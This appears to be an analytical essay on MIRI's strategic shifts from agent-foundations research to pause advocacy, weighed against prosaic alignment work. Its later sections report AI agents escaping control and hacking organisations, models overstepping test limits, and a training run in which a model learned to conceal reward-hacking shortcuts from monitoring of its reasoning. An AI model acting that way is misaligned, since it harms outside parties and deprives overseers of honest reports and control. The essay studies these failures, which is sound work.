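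The 2017 programme was a different bet from agent foundations because it tried to supply the systems as well as the theory. If it succeeded, the theory would fit the systems, because MIRI would have designed them around what it understood. But the programme also had to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) before deep learning did, because Soares wanted the first AGI to rest on foundations that people could align. MIRI's yearly spending peaked in 2020 and never exceeded $7.7 million.

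In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI kept this research secret, so outsiders cannot tell either.

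Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, not agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of agent-foundations research as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation, whereas older models take the boundary as given. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which models a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. The agent-foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it, and it lasted until June 2024.

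MIRI pursued the 2017 programme for almost four years, and the people who led it judged that it had not worked. When MIRI closed the agent-foundations team, it praised the team's "stellar work" and said it was doing so because of a forecast about future results. This difference matters to anyone who treats MIRI's experience as evidence.

### The turn to policy

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for a better plan, supported both research programmes on a smaller scale and wrote up its views. It had lost hope in its own project, but it did not join the researchers working on today's models because it still thought most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the main difficulties away. That left it without any research it strongly believed in. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could hope for a miracle and try to be ready for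 it.

In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced that Malo Bourgon had become its chief executive and that research was no longer its top priority. In a January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would now try above all to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Its communications would support the policy work, and research would continue at a lower priority.

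According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop for a very long time. Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under its legal umbrella as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided on a full separation.

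A shortage of money does not explain this decision. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years and more than it typically had when it ran fundraisers.

### What had changed

MIRI's reasons at each step concern the time left, the kind of AI that companies will build, the difficulty of the research, and how open the public and policymakers are to a halt.

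| | Dropping the 2017 programme (2020) | Turning to policy (2023) | Closing the agent-foundations team (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Progress too slow for how soon AGI might come | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stronger than some at MIRI expected | Results unlikely in time |
| Paradigm | None given | AGI might need few or no new algorithms | None given |
| Tractability | Failure due to execution, difficulty or flawed theory | Field far from the understanding it needs | Too little hope in this line of theory |
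| Openness | None given | Public and policymakers more receptive than expected | None given |

Forecasts within MIRI left some room for research, even though the arguments about time sound decisive. In the fall of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. A majority said less than ten. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, though one answer of 52 years raised the mean considerably.

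Nine years from then is 2032. At the end of 2022, Wentworth had expected to finish his theory and turn it into something usable by about 2029, so someone could accept the median forecast and still think there was time. Soares and Yudkowsky must either have expected AGI sooner than most of their colleagues did or have thought agent foundations would take much longer than nine years, and the phrase "within the relevant timeframes" is consistent with either. A later MIRI statement allowed less time for research. MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

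MIRI's view of how long the research takes rests largely on its own experience, and its secrecy may have caused some of the slowness. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski writes that he thinks secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret results could help anyone. The idea was that a good enough result would lead to something, but it was never clear to him what. Secrecy can explain at most part of the slowness, because MIRI published a fair amount of its agent-foundations research. Still, slow progress by a few people who shared only part of their work is weak evidence of how fast a larger and more open field would move.

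The success of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weakened the case for the 2017 programme more than the case for agent foundations. If companies can reach AGI with few or no new algorithms, a rival method has almost no time to overtake deep learning. A theory of agents loses value only to the extent that it applies less well to deep learning than it would have to a successor.

The change in public opinion surprised MIRI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, and for a week it was the magazine's most visited page. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, then-majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

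Before this, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution because it thought an international agreement would be so hard to achieve. Even in 2024, Bourgon wrote that the policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. MIRI was choosing between two poor chances, and its decision would change if policy turned out to be less promising than it seemed in 2023, or theory more promising.

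### A pause, then smarter people

MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon writes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, so somebody has to make it safe eventually. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt this until it has increased human intelligence, and should then leave alignment to whoever is smarter as a result. One way to increase intelligence would be whole-brain emulation, or "uploading", in which a detailed copy of a person's brain runs on a computer. Other ways would change the brain biologically, for example through genes.

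This plan would spare governments the very difficult task of judging when researchers had learned enough to build superhuman AI safely. It is much easier to tell whether a method has made people smarter, and a failure would be far less dangerous.

The plan needs a very long pause, however. In the comments on the strategy update, one reader argued that raising intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades or generations, and that gene editing was not feasible because intelligence depends on thousands of genes. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, because the small effects of many edits add up. Even if editing works, the children would have to grow up, and if the first were born in 2030, they would not turn 25 until 2055.

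An upload would not have to grow up first, but nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to make one. Uploading would also bring back part of the danger. An uploaded person could think faster than other people, copy themselves and modify their own mind, and ordinary people might be unable to defend themselves in a conflict. Other commenters feared for the uploads, because whoever owned the server they ran on would have absolute power over them.

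In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on another forum, a commenter suggested that the last AI models built before a pause could shorten the wait by speeding up research on uploading. Choosing when to pause would then be difficult, since a later pause would leave better research tools but allow more dangerous systems to be built first.

A reader asked why MIRI did not invest heavily in enhancing human intelligence if so much depended on it. A MIRI staff member answered that it probably made more sense to encourage others to do this work than to do it directly. MIRI is therefore relying on other people both to impose the pause and to make use of it.

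### Who would use the extra time

A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop the kind of research a pause is meant to make time for. Even if the plan was to raise a generation of more intelligent people, the commenter argued, MIRI should want to give them as much useful earlier work as possible.

In the worked example, the programme lowered the chance of a bad outcome by about 1.24 percentage points, and its leverage in the long scenario was 0.06. If there were also a 10% chance of a pause long enough to turn any scenario into the long one, the value of the research would rise by 39%, to 0.9 × 0.01236 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 0.0171. Anyone who works for a pause and thinks it might succeed should therefore value slow research more highly.

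That figure is probably too high, because a pause in AI development would also hold back new ways of building AI. In the example, the chance that the theory fits was 0.6 in the long scenario, partly because a naturally long timeline gives new methods more time to appear. If the chance of fit stayed at 0.3, its value in the short scenario, the increase would be 14%.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI still paid for some alignment research and expected to support more. He said it was open to both alignment projects and other projects, whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one. But its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

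In terms of the example, Bensinger answers that r, the amount by which the programme raises the chance of having a theory in time, is very small. If every r were a tenth as large, a pause would still make the research 39% more valuable, but the gain would rise only from about 0.12 to 0.17 of a percentage point. MIRI could then reasonably spend its money on something else.

This is a better answer than the one in the newsletter. A pause would ease the worry that results will not come "within the relevant timeframes", and a pause long enough for edited children to become researchers would remove it almost entirely. Such a pause would last about three decades, which is about as long as the "decades" Demski expects between abstract research and application. That leaves the belief that this line of theory, or unenhanced people in general, would fail even with thirty years to work. The evidence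 for that belief is thin, since no more than a few people have worked on the theory at any one time.

Another commenter wanted to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment. On that measure, a year's delay in which nobody learns anything is worth nothing. If each factor grows in proportion to the effort people put into it, the product is largest when they divide their effort equally. This applies to the combined effort of everyone working on the problem, so MIRI could work only on delay without any loss, provided that enough other people did the research and had funding for it.

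MIRI and the team also had good reasons to separate that were unrelated to hope for the research. One commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, because the team's research might be critical if AI systems could soon help to finish it. But after talking to the researchers, the commenter decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise money and choose their own topics. Another commenter thought MIRI could now take more controversial political positions without putting off the research's potential funders.

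### The charge of overconfidence

Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed with the new strategy in a footnote to the strategy update. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought its advantage over others in the longer term was in research. She wanted technical work that would help regulators, such as safety standards and ways to measure risk, and thought MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to contribute theoretical frameworks. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

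Those three years are nearly over, and governments have not agreed to a halt. Some of the most striking calls for a way to slow down have come from inside the companies, which fits Thiergart's emphasis on the companies. But this does not show that more technical work at MIRI would have led to those calls or made them come sooner.

A commenter on the strategy update objected that conceptual progress can come suddenly. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein dropped that idea in 1905. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin also seemed to be doing something strange until they presented work that changed everyone else's mind. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same basic assumptions, and concluded that their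 lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

These examples support the claim that outsiders may not see progress coming, but they do not show that progress is quick. Darwin had worked out natural selection two decades before he published it in 1859, and Newton did his early work on gravity about two decades before his *Principia* of 1687. The examples are also all successes, and many people have worked on strange ideas for just as long and found nothing.

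The point about shared assumptions is stronger. Suppose ten approaches each have a 3% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. If they all depend on the same assumption, that chance may be little more than 3%. MIRI's experience should therefore lower confidence in approaches like MIRI's much more than in approaches that start from different assumptions. The commenter wanted more people working from different starting points, and worried that a general move into policy would leave fewer people doing so.

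Another commenter had disagreed with MIRI in 2011 because it seemed too confident that it could quickly build and align AI. The commenter now wrote that MIRI was probably too confident that alignment was out of reach. The commenter saw about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment failed, and about a 50% chance of losing it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. The commenter thought the combined chance of about 75% was more than enough to justify a pause.

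So a person can support a pause without sharing MIRI's pessimism about research. The case for giving up on theory depends much more on that pessimism, because if theory has even a moderate chance of succeeding, a pause gives it time to do so. But one MIRI staff member wrote that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, he would be much less keen on government intervention.

If MIRI is wrong, the error could also harm its new work. A public campaign based on the claim that alignment is very hard would lose credibility if researchers seemed to make progress, even if they had not. The commenter from 2011 added that mistakes in such a campaign could discredit everyone who calls for a pause. One reader thought MIRI had already done harm by demoralising young researchers who might otherwise have worked on the problem. Another, also demoralised by the announcement, replied that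 MIRI should do what it thinks will work rather than keep up a hopeless project to encourage other people.

### The bet on advocacy in 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said it affected their thinking. MIRI released a draft treaty with the book, which its Technical Governance Team then developed into what MIRI (2025) describes as an illustrative international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Rahman, a member of the team, explains that the agreement would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a chip widely used for AI, to be registered. Manufacturers commonly sell H100s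 in servers of eight, so the rule would cover anything larger than two such servers.

In 2024 MIRI did not know whether the people who had funded its research would pay for advocacy. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of its $6 million goal. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The fundraiser and these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

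MIRI had planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, by then mostly on governance. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily AI news and commentary service, and reported that the Technical Governance Team had six new papers at a machine-learning workshop. Since then MIRI has published memos on China's willingness to negotiate and on the danger that AI agents will soon be able to keep running outside human control.

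The public has also become more receptive to MIRI's message. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable AI. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post. It drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

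Accidents also helped MIRI's advocacy. Bourgon had argued in 2024 that early policy work might be useful after a serious but survivable AI disaster. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that in the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped control within OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies.

It is hard to say how much of this change MIRI caused. Coxon and the other employees had seen the technology firsthand, and the incidents would have alarmed people even without a book. The change shows that MIRI was right in 2023 to expect the public and policymakers to take the danger more seriously, but it is still unclear whether they will agree to what MIRI wants. At a forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

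The pause that others have in mind also differs from the one MIRI's leaders need. Anthropic wrote of a temporary pause that would let society and alignment research catch up, and the employees wanted the option to buy time. A pause of a year or two would be far too short to raise a generation of smarter researchers. It would mainly help research already under way, with people who already knew the subject. The more likely a short pause is compared with a long one, the stronger the case for having kept such people at work.

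### The theorists after MIRI

Garrabrant and his colleagues left MIRI to work as independent researchers. A supporter who tried to find them a new home in 2024 expected most of them to work, at least at first, under an umbrella organisation that would handle administration while each pursued their own research. The team had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

Demski kept working on tiling. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, he had no funding and had set up a page for monthly donations on Patreon. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest donation level to make up a salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up for it. His Manifund request was also meant to pay for this research. Small donations and short grants are an unreliable way to fund work that may take decades, and researchers who depend on them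 have to spend part of their time asking for money.

People who worked at MIRI disagree about what its research achieved. MIRI now writes on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, who then worked there, said that in his personal view agent foundations had been a "slam dunk at the time", because the team did a lot of good research and its ideas became fundamental to discussions of agency in AI. He thought a later research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had also been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing.

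Sabien judges agent foundations by its influence on how people think, and the team may well have met that standard. But MIRI began the research to help people build safe AI, and by that standard the work remains unfinished, since no AI company is known to have built a system on it.

One former MIRI employee has moved the other way, from communications to research. Gretta Duleba built up MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky write and launch the book. On January 1, 2026, she began working full time on alignment research with Wentworth, studying his theory of abstraction. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) explains that she had always been better suited to mathematical problems and that she left MIRI on good terms. When a reader was surprised that MIRI still did technical research, she replied that MIRI had reduced this work but never stopped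 it, and that because nobody there wants to halt AI forever, "we're going to need a technical alignment solution".

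## The view that work on today's systems pays more

Many safety researchers agree with Duleba that somebody has to solve alignment, but they look for the solution in the kind of AI that companies already build. They claim that another year of work on today's safety methods does more good than another year on the theory of agents. They can hold this view without believing that today's methods are good enough.

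### Preparing for AI that needs no new ideas

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at Berkeley, made the case for prosaic alignment in a November 2016 essay. He asked what would happen if someone built AGI without discovering anything new about how intelligence works, by running known learning methods with far more data and computing power. He put the chance of this above 10%. He thought that even in 1990, someone forced to describe how AGI might work could have given the same family of methods a 10 to 20% chance, and that those methods had done surprisingly well since.

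A 10% chance was enough for his argument because he thought such a system would be dangerous and nobody knew how to make it safe. His example was an organisation run by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. The reward in this case was profit, which is much easier to calculate than what people want. The organisation might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort its rivals and manipulate governments. Companies could tightly restrict such systems, but any company that loosened its restrictions would gain an advantage over the rest.

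Christiano saw little reason to wait until an AI system exists before working on its safety. Having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but it would not give them an approach if they had none. He also argued that not knowing the design reduces the value of their work by only a limited amount. Suppose the right safety method depends entirely on some unknown feature of the design, and researchers prepare for the most likely possibility, which has a 25% chance of being correct. Knowing the answer in advance would then make their work at most four times as valuable. Jonah's 2013 objection that there might be ten billion possible designs is weaker here, because Christiano expected only a few major architectural choices to matter.

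He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was about ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. On that figure, even someone who gave AI only a 30% chance of arriving within 15 years would get 81% of the expected value of an hour's work from that case. That person would be betting on the less likely future, as agent-foundations researchers sometimes do, but on AI arriving early rather than late. The calculation assumes that an hour's work is equally useful whenever AI arrives, apart from the effect of how many others have worked on the problem. This is plausible for a method that developers can apply to their next model, but much less plausible for an unfinished theory.

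Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning such a system was probably impossible. Christiano replied that such a claim has to rule out every possible solution, and that nobody had an argument nearly rigorous enough to do that. He added that strong evidence of impossibility would be very valuable, because it would show that people could not catch up later and had to coordinate instead. Careful but unsuccessful attempts to align real systems would also be better evidence for MIRI's current pessimism than slow progress by a handful of theorists.

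Ten years later, the probability of Christiano's premise looks much higher than 10%. The leading AI systems are still neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. Most use the transformer, an architecture from 2017, but inventing it didn't require a theory of thinking.

### What the funders found

When Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's agent-foundations research in 2016, it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

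MIRI chose five recent results for Open Philanthropy to examine. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned programs that reason about computations like their own. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers took part in the reviews. They found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, though they considered one paper a real technical achievement. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

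Most of them also did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Transformative AI means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The four advisers were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They did not work for MIRI, but they had a stake in the alternative, work on today's systems. A few months earlier, all four had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

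The sample had limits too. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would add. That was sensible for deciding on a grant, but it made the review a poorer guide to the best that theory could do. MIRI considered one of the five, logical induction, more impressive than its older work, but had not yet written it up, so no outside academic reviewed it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

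Logical induction then changed the funding decision. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very favourably, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

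Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the first review, published his own assessment in 2017. He estimated that a mature version of the theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there was little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance if there was a reasonable amount.

He mainly doubted whether the theory would apply. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a fault. He also noticed that AI researchers had taken up other ideas from MIRI, such as corrigibility, but showed little interest in this one. He knew this was imperfect evidence, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a real advance in philosophy.

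In the earlier worked example, the chance that a finished theory both fits and makes the difference averages 7.4%. Dewey's 10% is similar, though his "significantly help" is a less strict test than making the difference. A sceptic and a supporter could therefore agree about the odds but disagree about the alternatives. Dewey preferred training AI to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, so that a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps people had endorsed. He was about 75% confident that other research, and this kind in particular, was more promising than MIRI's.

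One commenter worried that Christiano's version of this approach looked better than MIRI's only because far fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Dewey admitted that little work had been done on it. He did not want MIRI to stop, since hardly anyone else would do its research, but he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### How soon a mistake comes to light

Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research works best when it stays close to the latest machine learning. The main reason to think so is that experiments expose mistakes. Suppose one research idea in ten is good. A researcher who can test an idea every month has a 65% chance of finding a good one in ten months, while a researcher who needs all ten months to judge a single idea has a 10% chance and may meanwhile have built other work on a bad one.

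MIRI predicted that the 2016 reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, nobody could tell from a poor review whether the research was on course. Checking the proofs does not settle this either, because a correct proof can be about the wrong kind of system.

In reply to Dewey, Soares gave an example of a mistake that practice did not correct. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programs written this way ran well enough, but the choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares also expected that if a careful team failed to align its AI, the team would most likely be able to see that the system was misaligned but not know how to fix it in a reasonable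 time.

Even finding a mistake can take a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but had missed some transcripts. When it found them in August, it discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

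An error in an empirical programme went unnoticed for about seven months. But once Anthropic knew what to look for, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Theorists have no such archive to search when they suspect that one of their assumptions is wrong.

### Manheim's reply

In 2023 David Manheim, co-author of the survey of arguments for agent foundations, wrote that this contrast between theory and practice overlooks how much one helps the other. He added that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers had identified years before. Readers asked for examples, and one thought that a few good ones would prove his point but that it was very easy to remain sceptical without them.

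Manheim offered two examples. The first was mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of this research responds to an earlier worry that AI systems might one day deceive people. The second was research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Manheim connected this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A critic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematical. Manheim replied that the critic was using the word too narrowly, and that he was happy to call the work "foundational conceptual research" instead.

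This concedes a good deal, because the examples suggest only that clear thinking about future AI has helped experimenters, which few of them would deny. They don't suggest that theorems about agents have helped. Manheim mentioned a better example in passing, the quantilizer. An ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest score, which may be high only because the score is flawed. A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might ordinarily take and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of them. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, however the score is flawed. This theorem addresses a real problem, but it is useful only where ten times the ordinary harm would be tolerable, and Manheim gave no case of a developer relying on it.

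His argument about resources, which does not depend on examples, was that moving people from mathematical work to language-model safety would gain little. He wrote that by 2023 safety research on language models was no longer badly short of money, and that many people suited to mathematical work were less suited to machine learning. A commenter added that mathematical research is very cheap because it needs no large computers. This is a good answer for a mathematician who dislikes programming, but a weaker one for somebody who could do either kind of work well, and it does not show that the field should train more theorists.

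Manheim also warned that methods good enough for AI at about the human level might fail for superintelligence. A mathematician in the comments compared alignment to a series of waves. The first is stopping language models from saying offensive things, and surviving each wave only lets people face the next. The mathematician expected intuition to fail in the later waves, as it did when physicists began to study very small things, and thought theory would then be one of the few guides left. That is a reason to keep some theorists at work, but the right number depends on how far present methods can go.

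### Whether present methods are enough

Researchers who work on today's models are often pleased with them but still worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about later ones.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not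 capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

METR also judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Its review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the critical verdict gives little reason to suspect that METR was lenient.

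The main reason for thinking current models safe is that they are weak, and that reason is the least likely to last because models are becoming stronger. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

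Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that much then depends on what a model has learned about limits. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 21% rate does not describe ordinary use, but it does suggest that training alone had not taught the model to stay within the task.

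The most instructive failure is a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

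If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The problem had grown by a quarter, and silent shortcuts had become four times as common. Someone who only counted the words would have thought the problem had more than halved, and even a careful reader of the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by about a tenth. In a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

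Google's run exposes a difficulty for Dewey's plan for AI that reasons in steps people approve, though the run was an accident and much cruder than what he had in mind. People can approve only the reasoning they see, and training a model to write acceptable reasoning may not change how it reaches its decisions.

### Why these flaws do not make the case for agent foundations

Google discovered this through an ordinary experiment, with counts and a comparison run. Its remedy, not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, required no theory of agency. The four incidents at Anthropic began with a faulty connection, and engineers can prevent the next one by checking that a test is cut off from the internet. Better training might also teach models to stop when they notice that a supposed simulation is real.

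Other weaknesses seem better suited to theoretical work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass them. This concern fits with Wentworth's call for measures that hold up under pressure. But Cotra's essay asks AI companies to be more open about their evidence, which they could do without new mathematics. She also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. Better experiments, closer monitoring, more disclosure and slower development are all possible responses to the same failures, and agent foundations has to compete with each of them.

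Some invented numbers show how much the failures help the case for agent foundations. Suppose someone gave prosaic methods an 80% chance of being enough, then lowered it to 50% after reading about these incidents. Suppose also that a finished, fitting theory would prevent disaster in one of every ten cases where those methods fail. Then d, the chance that such a theory makes the difference, rises from 2% to 5%. That is a large increase, but it still leaves a 45% chance of a failure that the theory would not prevent. Prosaic research also becomes more valuable, because there are more failures for better methods to avert.

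Theory would be the natural remedy if the failures had a common cause that more experiments could not remove and that a theory of agents explained. The hidden shortcuts might be such a case. If every way of supervising a model's reasoning taught it to conceal something, a general account of when training produces concealment would be more useful than another training run. But a single accident cannot establish that every way does, and Google's comparison run suggests that a simple change in training can avoid the problem.

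## The view that AI can finish what human theorists start

People might need decades to work out a general account of when training teaches a system to conceal its reasoning. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that they may not have to finish such work themselves, because AI systems able to do research may arrive first and could continue the unfinished theory much faster. If this works, the theory may still be completed in time, even if human theorists could not have finished it alone.

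### Nesov's argument

Nesov's post is only three paragraphs long. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may be able to do alignment research before human theorists have finished agent foundations.
2. How well people can direct those systems along a line of research depends on how well people already understand it.
3. Partial progress improves that understanding, even if it has no practical use yet.
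4. Partial progress on agent foundations is therefore valuable even if timelines are short.

The argument is that earlier human research would direct an AI's work as much as speed it up. With even a half-finished theory, people could ask the AI for something specific and rely less on its own judgement about which questions matter. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability might pay off before AIs can do the research, and so might AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

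In the worked example, 73% of the value of agent-foundations research came from the long scenario. Nesov wrote that the case for a hand-off does not depend on giving long timelines much probability. Kabir Kumar commented that a more accurate title would say that the value of long-horizon research under short timelines is "prompting future AIs".

Another commenter compared this to research on ageing, where the data people collect now will make it easier for AI to take over the work later. The comparison is imperfect because data on ageing take decades to collect, however clever the researcher is, while proving a theorem doesn't require such a wait. An AI good enough to finish a theory of agents might also be good enough to start one, in which case the human head start would save very little time. Nesov's argument therefore works only if people contribute something the AI could not easily produce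 itself.

### What the AI systems had to start with

In 2025 there was little evidence about how AI would continue human research in mathematics, but now there is plenty. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results that solve or make substantial progress on open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

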